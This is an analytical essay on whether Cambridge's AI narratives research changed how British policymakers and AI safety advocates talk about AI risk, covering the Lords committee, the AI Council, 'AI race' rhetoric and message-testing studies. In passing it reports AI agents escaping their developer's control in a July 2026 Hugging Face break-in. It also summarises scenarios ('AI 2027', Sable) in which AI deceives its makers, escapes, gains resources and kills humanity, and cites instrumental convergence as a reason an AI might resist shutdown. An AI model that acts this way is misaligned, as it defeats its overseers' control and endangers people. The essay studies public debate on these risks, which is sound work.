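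Researchers could test whether the word "rogue" shifts blame from companies to machines. They could give two groups different accounts of the same break-in, one about rogue agents and one about OpenAI's decisions, and ask each group who should pay for the damage. In earlier experiments, calling weapons "killer robots" did not change what Americans thought of them, which suggests that a single word may do little. But people did judge a chatbot differently when they were told it had caring or manipulative motives, and news reports about the break-in often described the agents' motives.

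## Whether policymakers changed how they talk about AI risk

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, dealt with superintelligent machines in half a sentence in 2018, but by January 2026 the Lords were holding a debate about them. Early in that period, the Cambridge researchers met politicians and officials and sent them evidence, and Cambridge later claimed that this had influenced government policy. It is much harder to establish whether politicians would have changed their language anyway.

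### The House of Lords committee

*AI in the UK*, the report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, came out in April 2018, seven months before the project's own report. The peers could therefore only have learned from the Cambridge team by reading their evidence or meeting them.

The peers begin the second chapter with a complaint close to the team's own view, that popular culture was "light-years away" from the mundane reality of AI. They could see why non-specialists might picture a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions". Witnesses who worked on AI blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting for giving the public too negative a view. Some added that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more immediate problems, as the Cambridge team would argue that November.

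The committee cited nobody from CFI in this discussion. For the complaint about Hollywood, it cited the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the online grocer Ocado, the Foundation for Responsible Robotics and Will Slocombe, a literary scholar who had spoken at the project's first workshop. For the distraction argument, it cited Walsh again and John Naughton, a professor who writes about technology. It also cited the Royal Society, but for its earlier work on public attitudes to machine learning. Slocombe does connect the project to the committee, although Cambridge never claimed this. But he was already an expert on the subject when the organisers invited him, so his evidence mainly shows that the organisers and the peers listened to some of the same people.

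The peers also heard that journalists and scientists shared the blame with film-makers. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič accused scientists of exaggerating what AI could do to win grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter asked why AI researchers weren't helping journalists to find better stories.

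The committee concluded that the government should not intervene in how the media report on AI, or try to promote "an entirely positive view" of it. It wanted ministers to build public confidence in using AI and explain the risks instead. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) reproduces this passage. The Cambridge team also opposed controlling what people say about AI, but few people in a country with a free press would disagree with that.

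The peers wrote that they had discussed the prospect of superintelligence but believed the real risks were "far more mundane". *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, criticised them for setting the subject aside. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had sent them written evidence about the long-term safety of AI. Its director, Nick Bostrom, also appeared as a witness, but did not go into the dangers. The committee had therefore received a serious case for worrying about AI risk, but it sided with the witnesses who thought such worries premature.

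### What the peers learned in Cambridge

Six members of the committee visited CFI on 16 November 2017. Dillon told them that fictional stories matter to policymaking, and that the real danger was AI systems that were incompetent or poorly aligned with society's values, rather than malevolent ones. Dihal talked about Asimov's laws of robotics, and Singler described the short films her team used to survey public opinion.

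Five days later the committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, wrote a letter calling the team's contribution "revelatory". According to REF 2021, he added that the committee had not previously considered the effect of fiction on public perception "in such a manner". The letter is good evidence that the presentation impressed him, but it doesn't show how the presentation affected the committee's conclusions, which the peers published five months later.

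The peers had also come across part of the argument before they went to Cambridge. O'Connor made her remark about headlines in answer to question 10 of more than 200, so the peers must have been asking journalists about sensational coverage early in the inquiry. The written evidence from Slocombe, Walsh and Naughton has lower reference numbers than the evidence CFI sent that December, which suggests it arrived earlier too.

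The visit may have changed the committee's emphasis. On 19 December the peers devoted their last hearing to "public narratives" about AI, and they later used the phrase in a heading in their second chapter. But politicians used the word "narrative" long before Cambridge researchers studied stories about AI. UK Parliament's *What do the public need to know about AI?* (2017) lists Spiegelhalter and two other professors as the witnesses, none of them from the project.

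The peers did not treat stories as a priority, whatever they took from the visit. None of the main recommendations in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), the notice that launched the report, concerns stories. Stephen Cave attended the launch and gave an interview to Future Intelligence, a group that campaigns on the social effects of technology, but in the published account he discusses regulation and the education of developers. The clearest borrowing was by Cave and colleagues, who quoted the committee in "Scary Robots". They used its view that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" to show that public communication was going wrong.

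Ministers were more enthusiastic about narratives than the peers on the committee had been. In their reply of June 2018, they promised to work towards "a more constructive narrative around AI" and to move the debate in a healthier direction. The committee had warned them against promoting an entirely positive view. A constructive narrative need not be entirely positive, but ministers did not explain how the two differed.

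The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. According to Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament, Clement-Jones complained of both "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" and blind optimism. He said the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk". Lord Holmes, another committee member, warned that AI could become "the latest GM" unless the public felt involved. Both men sounded much like the Cambridge team, whose report came out that month. But the comparison with genetically modified crops was already in the committee's report, where the peers credited it to witnesses from other institutions.

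### The case study Cambridge submitted

Cambridge's case study for the Research Excellence Framework covers far more than policy, including exhibitions, broadcasts and work for Boeing. The table shows its main claims about government and public debate, with the evidence Cambridge listed.

| Claim | Evidence listed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The research informed the Lords committee | The chairman's letter, CFI's written evidence and the committee's report | The letter came before the report, and the report's discussion of narratives cites nobody from CFI |
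| It contributed to government policy on AI and to the AI Council's group on narratives | A statement by Tabitha Goldstaub, the council's chair | She names the group but no policy |
| It caused a 2019 summit in Dubai to include a group on under-represented narratives | Proof that Dillon took part | Her attendance doesn't show why the organisers created the group |
| It helped UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, to understand how people use ideas of the future | A statement by UNESCO's head of futures literacy | It concerns a workshop method, not AI policy |
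| It informed civic debate | An article in *RealKM Magazine* | One republished blog post |

The claim that policymakers changed how they talk about AI risk has the least support. Gaskell (2019) summarised the project's report in a magazine article, illustrated with a picture adapted from *Terminator 3*, and ended by wondering whether anyone would follow the report's advice.

UNESCO praised the team more warmly. In December 2019 Dillon and her colleague Olivia Belton ran a session at UNESCO's forum in Paris, which more than 400 people attended. They based the session on their research for Boeing, in which members of the public played a storytelling game about self-flying aircraft. UNESCO's head of futures literacy, the skill of noticing the assumptions people make about the future, called the session "a significant step forward". A storytelling game may well teach that skill. But the official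 did not credit the team in that statement with changing anything UNESCO said about AI risk, and neither does Cambridge.

The project had a link to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, but Cambridge made no claim about the agency. The ITU's website hosts Dihal's slides for a talk in which she looked for academic partners for Global AI Narratives and planned to report to a UN summit in 2019. One slide quotes the Lords committee's praise for CFI, which was for bringing different academic subjects together. The slides are evidence of contact with a UN audience but do not record any change in the agency's language or policy.

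The case study also does not compare what officials said before and after they met the researchers. This would have been fairly easy, since Parliament publishes its debates and ministers publish their strategies. Without that comparison, readers have to rely on statements from people who had worked with the project. Goldstaub had hosted the team's research at her company's CogX festival every year from 2017 to 2020 and used it in her own book, so she is well informed but less independent than an official who had only read the report.

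### The AI Council

Goldstaub's claim about the working group is better supported than the others, because the government published the council's minutes. In September 2019 the AI Council (2019) chose to work on data, skills, and "narrative and perception". Members wanted to move public conversation away from the extremes and look at how other sciences had managed it. The Cambridge team had held a workshop on earlier technologies and had also complained about extremes.

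Several people at the September meeting knew the project. Besides Goldstaub, they included the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who had spoken at the third workshop, and Gila Sacks, a civil servant who had spoken at the fourth. Claire Craig, one of the seven people credited with the project's report, was also on the council. She missed that meeting but attended the next one, in December.

By then, according to the minutes of the AI Council (2019), the working group planned to map existing stories about AI, who tells them and where those people have influence. Members noted that "the narrator matters as much as the narrative". The minutes do not mention Cambridge, but one of the report's co-authors was present. Together with Goldstaub's statement, this is convincing evidence that the project influenced what a government committee chose to discuss.

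But the council and the Cambridge team wanted different things from stories about AI. The government's *AI Council* page lists "tackling negative perceptions" of AI as one of the council's aims, to boost the confidence of businesses and the public, and the September minutes mention "positive news stories". The Cambridge team had asked for more varied stories and for conversations in which researchers listen to the public, and had criticised hype as well as fear. A government that wants companies to adopt AI has more use for the finding that frightening stories put people off than for the finding that promises such as "too cheap to meter" also do damage.

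The group's work barely shows in the AI Council's main publication, the *AI Roadmap*. The roadmap makes 16 recommendations for a national strategy and has a heading on public trust and good governance, but none on narratives. The members may have decided that "trust" was a better name for the same subject. If so, the council dropped the project's most distinctive word from its headings within about a year of adopting it.

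### Stories as evidence

In *Storylistening* (2021), two members of the team, Dillon and Craig, went further and argued that officials should treat stories as a form of evidence, alongside scientific studies and economic data. Craig knew how officials use evidence because she had worked in the Government Office for Science before joining the Royal Society. The book's title distinguishes the method from storytelling, in which a government picks a story to persuade people of something it has already decided.

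Dillon and Craig described four ways a story can be useful, whether or not it is factually true. It can show a problem from a point of view that officials have missed. It can reveal how a group sees itself, and so how the group may react to a policy. It can work as a model, a simplified world in which a reader can follow causes and effects. It can also help people anticipate futures that a forecast based on past data would leave out.

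For example, an official planning for a country's dependence on AI could use Forster's "The Machine Stops" as a model with three connected parts: a system that does everything, users who forget how to do things for themselves, and repairs that nobody understands. The story can't be used to estimate how likely such a breakdown is, but it can prompt the official to ask who would still know how to run a hospital if the software failed, and then to look for an answer in data about hospitals.

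Choosing the stories is difficult because a minister can find a novel to support almost any policy. Dillon and Craig propose involving people who study stories professionally and considering other kinds of evidence too. That should prevent the crudest misuse, but literary scholars disagree with one another, as Hermann and Heffernan's criticisms of Cave and Dihal show. Scientific advisers also disagree, though they can often settle an argument with another experiment. A fair test of the method would have two teams of officials plan for the same problem, give only one team a set of stories and an expert reader, and then ask outsiders to judge which plan missed less.

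No British policy on AI appears to credit the method, but a similar exercise took place in June 2023 at the Cheltenham Science Festival, where people from government and the intelligence services met academics, engineers and artists to discuss narratives about AI. According to Visit Cheltenham, Reid Derby of the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser co-wrote the resulting report with the Bristol classicist Genevieve Liveley and the festival's Marieke Navin. They wrote that stories about AI tend to be either utopian or dystopian and can distort how professionals develop it, and they called for engineers to work with storytellers. The Cambridge team had made all of these points in 2018. Dihal spoke at a related event that October, so the two groups were at least in contact.

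Parliament's human rights committee has also heard from a researcher who studies such stories, Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton. The chair mentioned her work on "AI narratives" when introducing her, according to the UK Parliament transcript. This suggests that the subject has become a respectable specialism, but it doesn't show that legislators use its findings.

### The AI race

Talk of an "AI race" is a better test of influence than the Lords report, because Cambridge researchers asked people to stop using this particular story. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER warned against describing AI as a contest between countries, as politicians and companies had begun to do. In September 2017, for example, Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

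Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one. The talk can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. Leaders who believe the winner will take everything have less patience for consulting the public or agreeing on rules with other countries, and their rivals may start to race because they hear that others already are. A real race also tempts competitors to skip safety work and makes conflict between them more likely. If one wins, that country or company could gain great power over everyone else. The two researchers suggested describing AI instead as a shared project that could help all countries.

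The argument depends on the same steps as the project's central claim and is weak at the same one. Countries may compete because AI brings money and military power, and politicians may talk about a race because there is one.

During the Lords committee's visit in November 2017, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues from CSER discussed the danger of an arms race or a new Cold War over AI. They wanted countries to collaborate but were not optimistic about international restrictions. Five weeks later, Parliament's notice of the hearing on public narratives listed an emerging "arms race" among the topics, with the question "Is this a useful narrative?" The Cambridge researchers characteristically treated the race as a story that might do harm, and not simply as a fact, so this question is probably the best sign that the visit affected what the peers asked. The peers later recommended a global summit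 to agree on norms for AI.

Governments then used the language of racing more. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, urged America to win the technology competition with China. In January 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched a plan for AI by promising action to "win the global race". That July the Trump administration published its own plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. His wording was much closer to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended, although a government can talk about cooperation and still compete just as hard.

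Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then the usual story was that the United States and China were racing to build superintelligence, and that the winner would dominate the world. He argued that there was little evidence of the Chinese government pursuing this goal. Chinese companies do compete with American ones to make better and cheaper models, but that doesn't require either side to abandon safety in the hope of a final victory. He warned that if American leaders act as if China is racing to superintelligence, they may cause the race they fear.

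His second paper does not seem to have changed official language either. In February 2026 Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer, twice told the Lords that Britain was in a "global battle" over AI, according to Hansard (2026). In April the chair of a House of Commons hearing opened by defining "the frontier AI race" as a global competition to build and control the most advanced systems, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Neil Lawrence, the former workshop speaker, was one of the two witnesses about to answer questions.

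The Cambridge researchers met some of the right people early and clearly asked them not to describe AI development as a race, but politicians came to use that language more. The most likely reason is that it helps them. A minister can use it to ask for money and to answer anyone who wants to slow down. The warning may still be right, but this suggests that researchers have little chance of persuading governments to give up a story they find useful.

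### From Bletchley to 2026

In September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT's release, the British government published its National AI Strategy, a long document about growth. One sentence said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Safety advocates probably had more influence on that sentence than the narratives project, whose members had described AGI as decades or centuries away.

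In 2023 AI risk became central to British policy. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Some ministers still talked about AI risk in the older way. In June, Paul Scully, then a technology minister, warned that people who talked only about a Terminator-style disaster would miss the good that AI was doing. The Cambridge team had made almost the same point, but by 2023 many people were making it.

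On 26 October, Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity could "lose control of AI completely", but that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. He was speaking at the Royal Society, the project's partner. He quoted the statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed in May, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He did not take his warning from the Royal Society's 2018 report.

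A week later Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration also mentioned problems of control. The following week, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took evidence from Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative at the summit (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Five years earlier the Lords committee had recommended a global summit on norms for AI, but had thought the main risks were mundane.

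The mood had changed by the Paris summit in February 2025, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute.

Ministers still talked about control after the name change. In a Lords debate on 8 January, recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), the minister said the institute would distribute up to £15 million for research to keep advanced AI "controllable and reliable". The minister also noted that some experts expected AGI by 2030. When the Lords debated superintelligence three weeks later, the government said it was prepared to take further action but would not speculate about new laws, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

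In both debates the minister said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. The Cambridge team had asked communicators to be open about this kind of uncertainty. But ministers have other reasons to say this, particularly when they do not want to commit to a law.

Not all peers and MPs followed the government's line. In a debate on AI safety in December 2025, one speaker warned that without timely regulation it might be too late to get AI "back under control", according to Hansard. Two months later, Lord Ranger told the Lords that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. In June 2026 Lord Holmes, who in 2018 had worried about AI becoming the new GM, called for a law on AI under the slogan "Our data, our decisions, our AI futures" (Hansard, 2026). The next day another peer opened a debate on AI and human relationships with a Bible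 passage about human dignity (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

These speeches cover a wider range of concerns than the two extremes of doom and blind optimism that Clement-Jones described in 2018. The Cambridge researchers wanted this variety, but by then AI had also entered schools, offices and friendships, which gave politicians more to talk about. A handful of debates also cannot show how common each concern was. Someone could find out by counting the subjects raised in every parliamentary speech on AI since 2017.

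### ChatGPT, open letters and incidents

The release of ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation for the change. It let ministers try the technology for themselves, and the burst of political activity followed within months. But it cannot explain the sentence in the 2021 strategy, which came before it. It also cannot explain why British and American leaders shifted their emphasis from safety in 2023 to winning in 2025, when the models were more capable. Elections explain part of that shift, since Joe Biden's administration and Donald Trump's described the same technology very differently.

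The warnings from scientists and company executives are the most likely reason governments changed what they said about extinction. They came shortly before the change, and Sunak quoted one in his speech at the Royal Society. Politicians still cite AI developers as authorities. According to Hansard, in one Lords exchange about superintelligence, a peer argued for regulation because developers themselves had repeatedly asked for tighter controls. No minister appears to have credited the Cambridge project in a comparable speech.

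More recently, incidents have influenced the discussion. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 helped prompt the American investigations of OpenAI and gave politicians a real case of AI agents escaping their developer's control. It came too late to explain the Lords debates of the previous winter, when the evidence of danger still came mostly from forecasts and laboratory tests.

### The president and the film

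The Cambridge team argued that policymakers might absorb stories directly, and the best-known example concerns President Biden. In October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The film's villain is the Entity, an AI that escapes human control and tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

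Reed allowed that Biden was already worried about AI before he saw the film, although reporters and commentators often say that the film produced the policy. Biden had indeed joined a White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, before the film reached cinemas in July. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and had been alarmed by software that can copy a voice from a few seconds of recording, both dangers that a president can judge from experience. Much of the order dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs, which have nothing to do with the Entity.

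An older case shows what stronger evidence would look like. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked his most senior general whether it could happen. The general replied a week later that the problem was much worse than that. Officials began a review, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

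In Kaplan's account, the film prompted the president to ask a question, an official went away to answer it, and a policy on the same subject followed. Even then, the film only prompted the question, and the experts' answer justified the policy. Nobody has described a question that Biden asked because of *Mission: Impossible*, or a clause in his order that would be missing if he had not watched it.

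## Whether safety advocates changed how they talk about AI risk

Safety advocates were complaining about press coverage of killer robots before the Cambridge researchers held their first workshop. The Future of Life Institute ran into this problem in January 2015, when it published an open letter about building safety measures into AI. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter remarkably even-handed, contrasted it with CNET's headline about it, and accused BBC News of a falsehood.

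### What advocates said before the project

The Future of Life Institute's 2016 web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* described the typical article about Stephen Hawking's warnings, illustrated with an armed robot, and joked that such articles "succinctly summarize the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about". The institute thought these articles were wrong to suggest that the danger comes from machines that are conscious, evil or shaped like robots. It argued that a driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. People who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose hill they flood, and a very capable AI could be just as indifferent to humans. Such an AI would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection", because it could make money on financial markets and pay people to act for it.

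Much of the Cambridge team's later advice is already on this page. The institute blamed sensational coverage partly on the idea that "fear sells". It also concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, since AI researchers at its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico gave a median date of 2045 but some guessed hundreds of years. The Royal Society was less careful in its own forecast two years later. The institute has added to the page's reading list since 2016 and may have changed other parts, but its president, Max Tegmark, had already told newspaper readers in 2014 that real AI might not behave as it does in films.

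An advocate's claim that AI risk is nothing like the Terminator is therefore not evidence of the project's influence. It would be much better evidence if, after 2018, an advocate started asking who gets to tell stories about AI, which countries the stories come from, or how the public could help write them, because the institute's page did not cover those questions.

Other advocates had also rejected the Terminator as a picture of AI risk by the time the Cambridge team published its advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky said in a February 2018 podcast that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with the Terminator. His organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about AI since the early 2000s. The blogger skluug quoted his remark in a 2022 post, "AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not", and described this view as the consensus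 among leading communicators. The journalist Kelsey Piper, for instance, said in 2021 that films about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk.

The blogger, skluug, thought the consensus was wrong about the films. Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* series, attacks people because they try to switch it off, not because it hates them. Safety researchers worry about much the same thing. They argue that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to remove whatever could stop it from reaching that goal, which they call instrumental convergence. So an advocate who denies the resemblance and then describes machines killing everyone will only confuse the audience. skluug is right about the plot, but the films mislead people in other ways. Humans have a fair chance of winning the war against Skynet, which they might not have against something far cleverer than they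 are. skluug accepts this and suggests that advocates call the real danger "worse than Terminator".

The Cambridge researchers had been studying this question for five years by then, but the post does not mention them. Advocates also did not need to learn from Cambridge that bad communication could be dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda for safety research, lists "discourse impairment" as a type of risk, in which people fail to deal with a threat because they can't discuss it properly. It quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, on how hard it is to warn a public used to Hollywood's versions of the end of the world. Rees wrote this in 2013, so even this link to Cambridge is older than the narratives project. *ARCHES* adds that social science research on the subject "might be valuable", although the Royal Society had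 published some a year and a half earlier.

### Contacts

The project had better access to safety advocates than to politicians. Stuart Russell, Huw Price and Murray Shanahan all spoke at its third workshop, in July 2017. Price had founded CSER with Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who also helped to found the Future of Life Institute. The plan for CFI began at CSER. An idea from the workshops could have reached most of the leading advocates within a couple of conversations.

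Safety advocates could as easily have influenced the Cambridge team as the reverse. In the clearest borrowing on record, the team quoted a 2014 newspaper article that Russell and Tegmark helped write.

### From "Slaughterbots" to the extinction statement

Four months after the workshop, Russell and the Future of Life Institute released "Slaughterbots", a short film about autonomous weapons. In the film, a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them. Swarms of these drones then kill politicians and students, and nobody can tell who sent them. Russell appears at the end to say that the film only combines technologies that already exist.

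The timing, the personal contact and the story all fit the idea that the workshop influenced the film. In the story, the drones have no human form and no will of their own, and the danger comes from whoever buys them. But Russell had been campaigning against such weapons since at least 2015, and neither he nor the institute is known to have credited research on narratives. The institute also kept some of the old language. Its page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts real AI with the humanlike robots of science fiction, then calls autonomous weapons "slaughterbots" and "killer robots". The institute seems to have used the image of the frightening robot to campaign for a ban, but not to explain superintelligence.

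The institute came closest to following the Cambridge advice in 2022, when it ran a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to imagine a 2045 in which AGI had existed for several years without catastrophe. They wrote a timeline of how the world got there and short stories about a day in someone's life, and added a piece of art, music or video. The contest brought in new storytellers, as the Cambridge team had advised, and paid people around the world to attempt engaging utopias, which the team thought were hard to write.

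Of the things advocates did, the contest is the most likely to have been influenced by the Cambridge research. It came after the 2018 report, and its organisers had links to Cambridge. It also invited the public to write the stories, which matches a part of the advice that advocates had not thought of, or had only partly thought of, already. But the institute could have developed the contest from its own myths page, which had ended by asking readers, "What sort of future do you want?", and inviting them to join the conversation. The institute is not known to have credited Cambridge for the idea.

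In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the year's most famous warning about AI, the one-sentence statement on extinction that Rishi Sunak later quoted. It contained no story about robots or villains and did not explain how extinction might happen. The centre said it wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their concern, and a sentence without details gave the signatories less to disagree about.

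Rethink Priorities, a research group that works with many safety advocates, reported in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that 59% of the public also supported the statement, while 26% opposed it. The most common reason for opposing it, given by 36% of opponents, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. That is different from finding the danger absurd, so advocates who concentrate on showing that AI risk isn't science fiction may not be addressing opponents' most common objection.

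### Two stories about the end of the world

In 2025 advocates went back to telling stories, longer and more alarming than before. In April the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month account of the near future. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. OpenBrain's systems become far more capable than people and start to deceive the company. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI kills nearly everyone; in the other, the company slows down and humans stay in charge.

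The scenario's five authors explained that they extrapolated trends, ran war games, and asked a large number of experts for comments, all of which are forecasters' methods. They left much of the prose to one of the five, the blogger Scott Alexander, to make it more engaging. The result goes against some of the Cambridge advice. The 2018 report recommended a range of credible scenarios, whereas "AI 2027" has one main plot with exact dates. It is also about the kind of race that Cambridge researchers had asked people to stop describing.

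*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, followed in September. Alongside their arguments, they tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and computers, persuades people to help it, and destroys humanity. They present this as one way extinction could happen, not as a prediction. Sable has no body and no hatred of people, so the story follows every rule on the Future of Life Institute's myths page. But the book's title goes directly against the Cambridge team's request to convey uncertainty and avoid extremes.

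The book's promoters relied on endorsements and plain speaking. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a post about the campaign, describes how they asked people for praise to print with the book. Of seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some politicians praised it in private. The post's lesson about courage is based on these responses. The sample is biased because the promoters chose whom to ask, but it gave them a practical reason to think that blunt warnings did not put serious people off.

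Some fellow advocates thought both works were mistakes. Researchers at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI, and two partner organisations argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people push away reminders of their own death, so a title about everyone dying encourages them to stop listening. They also argued that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes the rapid progress in "AI 2027" feel unrealistic. They based these arguments on psychology and marketing research, and acknowledged that nobody had tested them directly on messages about AI.

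Their evidence from Google searches is more concrete but hard to interpret. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the one-sentence statement came out and then fell back, and the Bletchley summit that November hardly affected them. Searches about suicides linked to chatbots were far more common, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them in August 2025. But people who look up a news story don't necessarily want a law, and people who already accept a warning have no need to search for it.

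Advocates' campaigns in 2026 included street protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticised advocates for making hedged demands, such as that company bosses should commit to pausing if everyone else does. It argued that the movement had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. The article followed a violent attack that safety advocates had condemned but some other opponents of AI had celebrated. *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face break-in, complained that the movement had neglected ordinary people and left much of the talking to AI companies, which say more about what their systems can do than about the risks. The Cambridge team would probably have sympathised with both arguments, but they concern audiences and alliances and do not depend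 on a theory of narrative.

### How advocates test their messages

Advocates have been looking for evidence on how to talk about AI risk since soon after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, Yanni (2023) posted *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?* on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which funds a good deal of safety work. Yanni wanted to know which messages people remember, which persuade them to act and which improve their feelings about a "brand", and mentioned outdoor advertising as a possible channel. The first reply recommended the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that informs the public about threats to humanity.

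The Existential Risk Observatory has measured awareness of AI risk since December 2022. For *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it asked 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counts people as aware if their list includes AI, "robots" or "computers". The share counted as aware rose from 7% at the start to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory suggests that rapid progress in AI and news that summer about AI agents escaping control caused the last increase.

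If each survey had 300 participants, a rise from 24% to 34% is larger than chance would normally produce. The title still overstates the result, because the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and do not represent the whole American public. The Observatory itself doubts that the 34% means much on its own. The question is better than most polls in that it doesn't mention AI. But the answers don't distinguish a person who has read about the Hugging Face break-in from one who has watched *The Terminator*, since both might answer "robots".

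Other tests compare people's views before and after they see a message. In *AI X-risk in the News*, the Observatory added a 0-to-10 concern scale to its earlier questions about extinction and used it to compare news items. Noah Wilson, an advocate who wants to build a mass movement, had people read material on catastrophic risks for about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher wants, so results like these probably exaggerate the effect. A comparison group that read about something else would help, as would a second interview a month later.

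Only one of the tests was really about storytelling. For *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI that designs chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and half used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, and the researchers advised advocates to write vividly and, if possible, about identifiable victims. This advice is about how to tell a story, whereas the Cambridge team mostly studied which stories people tell. The advice about victims is also harder to apply to extinction, which would kill everyone, than to dangers that harm particular people.

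Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* compared different names for causes, rather than different stories. People liked specific causes, such as AI safety and preparing for pandemics, better than broad philosophies. Longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, was the least popular.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports the largest comparison of messages about AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation and its partners tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about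 children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method stops people from rating everything as important, which was a weakness of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But it gives only relative scores. A message about extinction could persuade many people and still come last because a message about their children persuades more. With three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can also lower a whole theme's score, as happened with mental health. In that message, the most story-like of all those tested, someone describes an AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often.

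Ten months later, a very different test was more encouraging for people who want to talk about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation. In the July groups, the script supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

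For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the later dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script included an admission that AI risk sounds like a Hollywood film, which encouraged these references.

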